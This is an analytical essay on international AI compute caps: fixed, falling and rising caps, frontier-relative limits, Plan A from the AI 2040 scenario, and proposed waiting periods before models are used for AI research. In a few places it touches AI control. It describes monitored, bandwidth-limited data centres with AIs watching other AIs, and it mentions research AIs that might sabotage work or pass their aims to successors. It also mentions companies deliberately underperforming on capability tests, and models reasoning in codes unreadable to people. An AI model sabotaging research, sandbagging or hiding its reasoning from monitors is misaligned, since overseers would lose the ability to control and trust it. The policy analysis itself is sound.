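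A developer might also link many small clusters over the internet to train one model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that failed, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or rely on their intelligence agencies. Most of these measures mean more surveillance, and Barnett thinks competent adversaries might still evade the checks on internet traffic.

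### Old models and caps set too low

Grandfathering gives the owners of old models less of an advantage under a well-judged falling cap than under MIRI's low one. In the scenario, the leader can keep using its first model, trained with 10^27 FLOP, but three years later a newcomer at the cap can train one with the same effective compute. Under MIRI's cap, newcomers could never match the largest old models if algorithms stopped improving. Owners can also improve an old model by training it further, so the limit on post-training would have to fall with the main cap. If MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP fell threefold each year, after three years it would be 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring begins.

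Ordering companies to delete their old models would not solve this. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below the existing maximum. An inspector can confirm that a shipyard has broken up a ship, but nobody yet has a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. As Barnett points out, ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte.

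The old models would be a more serious problem if they could do AI research. They could then improve algorithms without a new training run, and governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. When MIRI's researchers wrote the draft in 2025, they did not think existing models were capable enough for this. By July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* thought models might soon be, so grandfathering today's models in a treaty would be riskier than MIRI had in mind.

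A cap can also fall too far. Yudkowsky's ceiling is a ratchet because it only moves down. If a regulator assumed that algorithms improved 16-fold a year and they actually improved threefold, the cap would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, and the best permitted run would have about 1/150 of its original effective compute. The regulator could not raise the cap, but if it stopped lowering it, better algorithms would restore the starting level after about four and a half more years. In the meantime, people would go without new medical, scientific and commercial uses of AI that the original cap would have allowed.

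The argument for a ratchet is that a government can wait for better algorithms to make up for a cap that is too low, but if the cap is too high, it cannot untrain a dangerous model. A ratchet would also give developers less reason to lobby for a higher limit. The argument is persuasive if models slightly above the starting level could cause a catastrophe. If they would be only somewhat more useful and somewhat easier to misuse, several lost years are a large sacrifice. MIRI's draft treaty avoids a strict ratchet, since the thresholds can move either way and the treaty's technical body can exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe.

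### Holding algorithms still

If algorithms stopped improving, the cap would not have to fall. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think this case needs them. Without them, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks threefold a year until ordinary consumer computers are powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

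The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored facilities. An international body would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could pursue controlled research under monitoring, but no member state could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code of a monitored run, it would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

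This plan monitors people instead of computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to progress at the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think a large secret programme would probably be noticed, but a few people could develop a new approach to AI undetected on commonly available hardware.

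Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and in 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But AI researchers have already spread much of the relevant knowledge through the private sector. The paper acknowledges that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, which may still not work on AI.

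### How much compute algorithmic research needs

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a strict enough cap might slow algorithmic progress without a research ban. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in each innovation's original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible under caps of different sizes.

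About half of the innovations would have been possible even under a very strict cap, whether it limited total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or limited hardware to eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations and their inventors could test them without training a whole model. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s could repeat them in about 40 minutes.

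A cap on single training runs would have even less effect than these results suggest, because the study limits the total operations a researcher uses over a period. Under MIRI's cap, a developer could run any number of small experiments. Barnett also infers from the result that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, since those states already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

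The estimates come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They also leave out post-training and whatever the leading companies have kept secret. These omissions could make research seem to need less compute than it does. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for innovations that need less hardware. The 36 innovations don't show how well researchers would do under a cap, because their inventors worked while compute was relatively abundant.

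Algorithmic research may also need more compute over time. Among innovations that needed significant compute, total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continued to 2028, the median would be about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps near that level might slow progress. A cap of 10^27 FLOP that took effect in 2027 and fell threefold a year would meet this rising median around 2031. By then, the cap might be slowing the algorithmic progress that made lowering it necessary, but this estimate extrapolates two uncertain trends for several years.

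Automating AI research could make a falling cap harder to maintain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI developers. A fixed supply of computing power would slow them down by limiting how many experiments they could run in parallel. But Forethought finds plausible ways around this limit, partly because better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. It concludes that such systems might produce dramatically more advanced AI within months on the same hardware. To keep up, the regulator would have to lower the cap almost continuously, and a ban on human research would not stop the systems from doing the work.

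### Losing the ability to enforce a cap

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, lists algorithmic progress as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. Barnett rates each by how hard it would be to reverse. He thinks governments could undo the spread of untracked chips, though with difficulty. He gives continued algorithmic progress his worst rating, "almost impossible", because people can't unlearn a published method. He expects governments to need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

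Yet he does not recommend such restrictions today. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, follow the progress of AI capabilities and begin diplomacy, above all between the United States and China. These steps cost relatively little and would help enforce almost any cap, but they would do little to slow algorithmic progress in the meantime. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a government that waits two years must set its cap nine times lower to get the same effect, or 256 times lower if efficiency improves 16-fold a year.

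## Caps that rise in stages

A falling cap is meant to keep capability where it is. A government that wants more capable models eventually, but later than competition would produce them, needs a limit that rises. A staged cap starts at or below the current frontier and goes up in steps, either on dates set in advance or when developers have shown that the next level is safe. Each step lets the developer with the most unused chips jump ahead, which can undo the convergence that took place while the cap held.

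### A tenfold step

Suppose the cap on the leader, M and S stays at 10^27 FLOP for 18 months and then rises to 10^28. The followers' compute grows fivefold a year, as before. The leader also keeps buying chips at that pace, but it cannot yet use them all in a single training run.

| Months after the cap | Cap and leader's training compute | M's | S's | Leader's lead over M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
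| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 times |
| 18, before the step | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | none |
| 18, after the step | 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 times |
| 24 | 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 times |
| 35 | 10^28 | 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^27 | none |

M reaches the old cap after about 17 months and is level with the leader for less than four weeks before the cap rises. The leader already has enough chips to train at the new limit, while M can manage only 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and needs another 16 months to catch up. If the cap rose tenfold again at month 36, M would have been level for less than two months before falling behind by a factor of eight.

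The step also makes progress sudden. While the cap holds, better algorithms raise the effective compute of the best permitted run about fivefold, and the step then multiplies it by ten. Without a cap, the leader would have taken about ten months to make that tenfold gain, and would probably have released other models along the way.

The 18-month hold also delays the leader's 10^28 FLOP run by only a few weeks, because without the cap the leader would still have needed 17 months to get enough chips for it. Safety researchers get a year and a half in which no model is larger than 10^27 FLOP, but they get no experience with models between those two sizes.

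### Dates and conditions

Suppose safety researchers need 30 months, rather than the expected 18, to learn how to test a model trained with 10^28 FLOP. If the cap rises on a fixed date, the leader can train the model a year before anyone can test it properly. If the cap rises only once the tests exist, it stays at 10^27 FLOP for the extra year.

With that extra year, M has enough chips by month 30 for a run of 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so when the cap rises to 10^28, M is less than twofold behind instead of ninefold. Late safety work therefore helps followers, provided the cap doesn't rise until that work is done. But the leader now has enough chips for 5.6 × 10^28 FLOP, so it would have much more unused capacity if the agreement collapsed.

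The regulator would also have to revise the size of the step. After another year of threefold algorithmic progress, a 10^28 FLOP run has three times the effective compute it would have had at month 18. The regulator would have to raise the cap to about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, rather than 10^28, to permit only the model it originally had in mind. M could train at that limit immediately, and no gap would open.

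Requiring proof of safety before a cap rises gives developers a reason to fund safety research, but also to lobby for an easy test. A treaty could combine this condition with a schedule by setting an earliest date for each increase, and the cap would stay in place indefinitely if the proof never came.

### The schedule in Plan A

The most detailed staged proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects that without a deal, AI companies would fully automate their research in 2030. Its recommended policy, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement between the United States and China. The scenario presents this plan as a story, so its dates are illustrations, not binding deadlines.

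Plan A limits capability rather than training compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing. More capable models then come mainly from more chips, which makes the deal almost the reverse of a compute cap.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives a fuller account of the schedule. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* puts the initial pause at a couple of years.

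| Period | Limit on new models | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | No new frontier models, while existing ones stay in use | The two countries can inspect almost all AI chips |
| Early 2030s | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | They agree on each increase |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Nothing above the level of the best human experts | Researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably want what people intend |
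| From about 2040 | Gradual development towards superintelligence | A method of alignment that will also work for superintelligence |

The scenario places the long halt at that level on the view that people could still control such AIs without fully trusting them. Companies would run the AIs in guarded data centres whose outgoing connections are so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. During the halt, the AIs would work on alignment research.

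The last two conditions have no fixed date. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. Astral Codex Ten proposes waiting until 2100 if necessary, once aligned AIs control the most dangerous weapons and can prevent the agreement from collapsing.

Waiting for that handover carries risks. The main one, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that the deal falls apart, as the START nuclear treaties did after a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. Inspectors would also fail to find an estimated 1.5% of chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Plan A's steps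 depend on conditions, but these risks put governments under pressure to declare the conditions met within a decade or two.

It therefore matters who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would monitor computing power and threaten each other's data centres, but contains no decision procedures. "Both countries raise the ceiling together" describes what happens when they agree, but not what happens when American officials think a safety case is good enough and Chinese officials do not. If each side has a veto, the existing ceiling stays in place whenever they disagree, which is safer in the short run but harder to sustain for many years.

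Some supporters of a slowdown would prefer to raise the ceiling later. *AI 2040* includes an alternative, Plan S, which stops the development of more capable AI for much longer. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author says Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

### Limits that follow measured capability

In August 2026 the same group proposed rules that the US government could adopt without China. Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest rule, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A company could comply by using all its computing power to serve customers. The government would then let research resume under limits that it could tighten or loosen depending on how capable the models turned out to be.

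In the main version, companies must devote a minimum share of their compute to outside customers (for example, 70%) and another to published safety research (for example, 25%), which leaves 5% for everything else. The government would adjust these minimums based on a combined capability score such as Epoch AI's index, preferably with some private tests that companies could not prepare for. If models were improving too fast, it could raise the customer minimum from 70% to 72%, which would cut the remaining compute by two-fifths, from 5% to 3%.

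A capability score reflects compute, algorithms and data together, so this approach, unlike a falling cap, does not depend on a guess about algorithmic progress. But the correction comes late, because someone has to build a model before anyone can test it. Companies that now try to score well on benchmarks would also have a reason to score badly. Lifland and colleagues want outside evaluators to test the companies' internal models, which would make deliberate underperformance harder to hide.

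Another option caps the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research, and this cap could rise over time. The group prefers a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model for that work.

Its ideal, though, is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would examine each company's safety case, a documented argument that its systems are safe, and the government might require that the company cause less than a 1% risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe per month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer design, even one that was ten times less efficient, and would let the company advance whenever it had strong evidence of safety. Yet 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year, so the limit would need to be far lower if it applied for long. Lifland and colleagues also warn that risk assessments are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable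 to an incompetent or malicious government.

Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a lighter form of the same idea in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would define in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to be dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Until then, the policy would not slow them down. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they mainly recommend preparations that would be useful either way.

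### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses often argue that a limit stores up progress and later releases it all at once. They call the stored capacity an overhang. The argument has four premises:

1. While the limit holds, developers keep accumulating chips.
2. Researchers keep accumulating ideas that developers may not use.
3. When the limit rises or collapses, developers can use the chips and ideas together.
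4. The sudden advance is more dangerous than the same advance spread over a longer period.

A cap on training need not stop developers from buying more chips, because they can earn money from them by serving customers, but they might buy fewer than they otherwise would. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors already hold back because the costs are enormous and the returns uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. If investors doubted that a cap would ever rise, they would have even less reason to pay for clusters of that size.

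Whether unused ideas accumulate depends on what the limit covers. Under a compute cap, developers can use most new algorithms immediately. Only methods that need larger runs have to wait, though there may be many of these. Under Plan A, companies would publish their algorithms, and an international consortium would ban those it judged too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once.

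A planned step releases only part of the overhang. If the cap in the scenario collapsed after three years without ever having risen, the leader could go from 10^27 to 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP, a 125-fold jump instead of a tenfold one. By Davidson's figures for Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, or a day if it broke down in 2040.

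Some historical evidence suggests that an overhang can produce rapid change. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the AI boom as an example. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, and vast amounts of text were available digitally. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. But that growth took about four years, and no law had held it back beforehand.

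The harm done by the suddenness depends on what would have happened without the pause. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster hardly matters. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, building more chips during a pause could make matters much worse. The objection is therefore strongest against plans that deliberately add computing power while holding capability down, because an ordinary cap leaves the leader with no more chips than it would have bought anyway.

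### How to make the jump smaller

A regulator could replace a tenfold step every 18 months with a step of about 2.15-fold every six months. The cap would rise just as fast on average, but in much smaller jumps. M would need about 20 years to catch up, however, because the cap would rise almost as fast as M's compute. For the first few years, the leader would be between about four and ten times ahead.

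If the cap rose more slowly, doubling once a year, M would reach it after 2.3 years and could then use each increase immediately. Larger steps would make each advance more sudden, but how soon followers catch up depends on the cap's average growth rate. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the effective compute of the best permitted run would still grow sixfold a year, compared with fifteenfold without a cap.

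A government could also limit growth instead of setting a level. If it allowed each developer to double its own largest run once a year, the leader would advance no faster than under the doubling cap, but M would stay ten times behind. Plan A includes a limit on economic growth for a related reason. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the scenario limit growth to one doubling a year by trading shares of a fixed total of computing power.

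Limiting the supply of chips deals with the overhang more directly. Davidson would initially ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through software. If the agreement collapsed, the leader would have fewer spare chips. Governments could add chips later if software proved too dangerous, but few would agree to destroy existing data centres.

A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, also favours restricting the supply of chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, this person guesses that restricting supply could gain 15 to 30 years.

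Davidson concedes that starting with software has two drawbacks. Efficient small models may reason in internal codes that people cannot read, while larger models can do more of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Better software is also easier to steal than a data centre. He is unsure which approach is safer and prefers to start with software mainly because it is easier to reverse. A freeze on chips would also stop M at 10^26 FLOP, unless it limited each developer's total and let followers build up to the same amount.

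Plan A instead relies on the threat of destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the other broke the deal. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running. Davidson thinks a delay of even a few days in responding to a violation could be fatal, and doubts that governments could reliably detect one and respond faster than that. He worries most that they would choose not to respond.

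The follower has an especially weak reason to carry out the threat. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. Both countries also store chips where an attack can't reach them, but in the proportions from before the deal, when China had a tenth as much computing power. If China destroyed the American data centres and lost its own, it would again have only a tenth as much as the United States.

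### Whether followers would keep investing

While a cap holds, the leader's training runs cannot get any larger, so a follower can more easily justify the cost of catching up. A known date for the next step weakens this incentive, because M can work out that it will be level with the leader for only a few weeks. To match the leader's first run at 10^28 FLOP, M would have to increase its compute 100-fold in 18 months, or more than 20-fold a year. It might instead keep to smaller runs and improve its algorithms.

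If the step has a set date, the leader also knows when it will need more chips. At the current rate of improvement in chips, the same computing power costs roughly 45% less after 18 months, so the leader would save money by taking delivery shortly before the step. But it couldn't stop buying altogether, because M would then have slightly more compute when the cap rose.

If the cap rises only when a safety condition is met, neither developer knows when the next step will come. The leader can use its spare chips to serve its many customers while it waits. M may have borrowed to buy chips that it can't fully use, and its investors may refuse to fund more. The uncertainty therefore probably discourages M more than the leader. But followers such as M would benefit if the hold lasted until they caught up, while the leader would want an early decision. A regulator could expect both to offer safety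 arguments that suit their commercial interests.

Plan A makes it easier for followers to catch up by publishing all frontier AI research. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is one reason China would sign, because a country that is losing the race gains from an enforced tie. Davidson warns that if the deal collapsed and the data centres were not destroyed, China would have nearly as much computing power as the United States and access to the same algorithms, and its industrial strength might let it win. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the overall danger, but wants to see versions that preserve more of the current American lead.

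## Limits tied to the current frontier

Fixed, falling and rising caps are set in FLOP and affect the gap between leaders and followers only as a by-product, while a frontier-relative cap regulates that gap directly. It can be a ratio, which limits followers to a fraction of the compute used for the best existing model. It can be a lag, which makes developers wait a set time before they build or use models at the level the frontier has just reached. It can also limit the leader to a set multiple of its best follower's effort. No government has adopted such a cap, though an American export rule of January 2025 contained a related idea.

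### A tenth of the frontier

Suppose a treaty limits followers to a tenth of the frontier's effective compute. The leader, M and S again start at 10^27, 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, with the same growth rates as before. Suppose also that the leader pauses and trains nothing better than its first model.

The limit on followers is then an effective compute of 10^26. M is already at this limit, so it binds immediately. S's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so it reaches the limit after ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years. From then on, M and S are equal, and both stay at a tenth of the leader's effective compute for as long as the rule lasts.

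With r as the permitted ratio, F(t) as the effective compute of the best existing model and g as the yearly gain in efficiency, the limit in raw FLOP is:

limit(t) = r × F(t) / g^t

While the leader pauses, F stays at 10^27, so the followers' limit falls by a factor of three each year in raw FLOP. After two years it is 1.1 × 10^25, and M has to train with a ninth of the compute it used at the start. If the treaty instead allowed a tenth of the largest run in raw FLOP, the limit would stay at 10^26, and better algorithms would bring M level with the paused leader after ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years. So whenever the frontier stands still, a ratio rule needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, just as a falling cap does.

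If the leader keeps training new models, it benefits from the same algorithms as the followers. Their gains cancel out, so a ratio in raw FLOP works as well as one in effective compute. The next table compares three things the leader might do.

| The leader | Followers' limit after two years | S reaches the limit after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps increasing its compute fivefold a year | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | never |
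| Trains at a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 17 months |
| Pauses | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 months |

In the first row, the rule slows nobody. M's compute grows as fast as the leader's, so M would stay at a tenth of the leader's compute even without the rule, and S stays a hundred times behind. The ratio only stops M from growing faster than the leader. A government that wants slower progress would have to limit the leader separately.

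Kumar and Manning studied thresholds set relative to the largest training run, which would place extra duties on the models nearest the frontier (about 15 new ones a year within a factor of ten). A ratio cap set at the same threshold would instead reserve that range for the leaders. Several companies now train models in that range, so the regulator would first have to decide which of them count as leaders.

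### A lag in time

A lag measures the gap in months. In the scenario, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year without caps, so a tenfold gap equals a lag of about ten months. If the leader pauses, followers under a ten-month lag can catch up ten months later, while a ratio would hold them back indefinitely. If the leader speeds up, the same lag becomes a larger gap in effective compute.

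The main lag proposals limit how a company uses its own newest model, rather than when followers may build one like it. Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. A company that finished a model in January could sell it to customers immediately, but its researchers would have to work with an older one until October. This slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It also delays when the AIs doing research become capable enough to sabotage it or to give the next model their own aims.

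On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a shorter version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

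Anthropic itself is starting with a 14-day wait, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company may lengthen the wait later, and Amodei thinks even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

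The next table converts these periods into effective compute. The middle column shows how far the newest model researchers may use would trail the newest model in existence if the frontier advances fifteenfold a year. The last column assumes progress twice as fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

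| Lag | Gap at the scenario's pace | Gap at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 60 days | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 90 days | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| 9 months | 7.6 times | 58 times |

So a lag tightens automatically when progress accelerates, which is when its supporters most want it to. But a 14-day lag leaves little difference between the two models at either pace.

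Lifland has modelled how much the waits would delay AI progress. He makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland considers the idea promising and wants a longer wait.

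Häggström considers 14 days grossly inadequate. In his optimistic case, six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits total 12 weeks. Even that overstates the delay, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's other announcement, that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Because the rest of the company's research went on, the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days in Lifland's model, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

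Whether a lag binds followers depends on its wording. If M made Anthropic's promise, it could use each new model for research on the day it finished training, provided the leader already had a better one. The proposed law would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), describes the law's targets as companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. The law would presumably not cover S, but it might cover M. "Significantly greater capabilities" could mean greater than those of M's previous model or greater than those of anyone's model, and only the first reading would bind M.

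A lag that bound only the leader would narrow the gap. By Lifland's estimate, the leader would reach automated research roughly two months later, while M would not be delayed. If the leader sold access to its new model immediately, M could use it for research while the leader was still waiting to do so, unless the law also restricted customers. Under the passage Lifland quotes, a customer could not use the new model to improve a frontier model, but might be allowed to use it to improve a model a tenth of the size.

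### Twice the best follower's effort

The leader can also be capped at a multiple of the followers' level, chosen according to how large a lead it needs rather than how far behind the followers are. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) suggests that American laboratories could set their research and development spending at, "say, 2x China's".

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research does not divide perfectly into parallel tasks. So if both laboratories have equally capable AI, Parrack expects the 3.5-fold advantage to make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5.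 If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, a laboratory with twice its rival's research compute would work about 1.4 times as fast, and its lead would still grow.

The United States could devote more compute to research than China does without giving up much for other uses. In one of Parrack's examples, the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and China devotes half of its compute to research. If the United States matches that amount, it has about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. If it used twice as much as China for research, it would still have 16 times as much left, and research would take about 11% of its total. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at 16 to 1, in which case research would take about 6%.

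Parrack also thinks slower research might not delay the United States much overall. OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays. A lead is also not worth much if China can catch up overnight by stealing model weights and algorithmic secrets, so Parrack would use the spare resources to improve security.

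These figures cover a company's whole research effort. Applying the same multiple to training compute in the scenario would limit the leader to twice M's largest run, with the following results.

| Years after the limit | M's training compute | Leader's limit | Leader's largest run to date | Leader's run without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
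| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^29 |

The leader starts with ten times M's compute, so it has to wait a year before it may pass 10^27 FLOP. Better algorithms let it surpass its first model in effective compute after about seven months. After the year is over, the rule holds the leader to twice M's compute, so it grows only as fast as M and stays a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

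M's pace might change, however. If its compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, the leader would have to wait 15 months and could then grow only 3.6-fold a year itself. Followers also learn from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. A limit on the leader would give followers less to copy, which would slow them down and so lower the leader's limit. This makes a multiple attractive to anyone who wants AI to develop slowly. It also makes the gap less likely to close than the simple arithmetic suggests, which matters to a government worried about its lead.

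M could also use the rule against the leader. As long as M trains nothing larger than 10^26 FLOP, the leader may not exceed 2 × 10^26, even if M is buying chips for a run ten times that size. M could then jump past the leader's limit before the leader could respond. The danger is greater if several followers can combine their chips. Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. In that case, a limit tied to the largest Chinese laboratory would have been too low from the start. Tying the limit to China's total compute would account for pooling in advance.

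Setting a multiple also requires a government to decide how large a lead it needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, Qian suspects that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government that took that view would reject any multiple, because a larger one would always seem safer, such as three times China's effort instead of two.

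### The open-weight exemption in the AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, briefly tied export controls on model weights to the best model that anyone could download. Kumar and Manning note that the rule used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify controlled models. The controls covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted any that were weaker than the best open-weight model.

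A company that wanted to send the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to a data centre in a country the rule restricted would have needed a licence. If another developer then published the weights of a stronger model, the company would no longer have needed the licence, because a foreign buyer could already download something better. The restriction therefore covered only closed models stronger than the best open model, and its threshold rose as open models improved.

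This avoids a weakness of a fixed threshold, which keeps restricting models long after they become widely available. But it lets whichever developer publishes the strongest weights set the reference point. A single release from China could have freed a whole group of American models from control. An American company could also have freed its own older closed models by publishing a better one, so the export control would have rewarded companies for publishing stronger weights.

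The exemption concerned exports, so it never limited what anyone could train. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, so regulators never had to settle a dispute about which of two models was weaker.

### Finding the frontier

A regulator can't set a cap at a tenth of the frontier without knowing where the frontier is, and leading developers keep much of their work private. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, relays the point that companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and that the recent acceleration is clear only when analysts include those models. If the leader's best internal model has three times the effective compute of its best public one, a follower limited to a tenth of the public frontier is thirty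 times behind the internal model.

Inspectors could ask the leader in confidence how much compute it had used. But they would have to tell the followers their limit, and anyone who knew that the limit was a tenth of the leader's compute could work out the leader's figure. Companies that treat their training compute as a trade secret would object, and a foreign government might find the number useful. A regulator could hide the exact figure by announcing limits in broad steps, but this would make the ratio less exact.

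A limit based on a time lag depends on a date instead of a FLOP count, but only the company knows when a model finished training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its postponed pre-training run or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, and so which uses of a new model the 14-day wait forbids.

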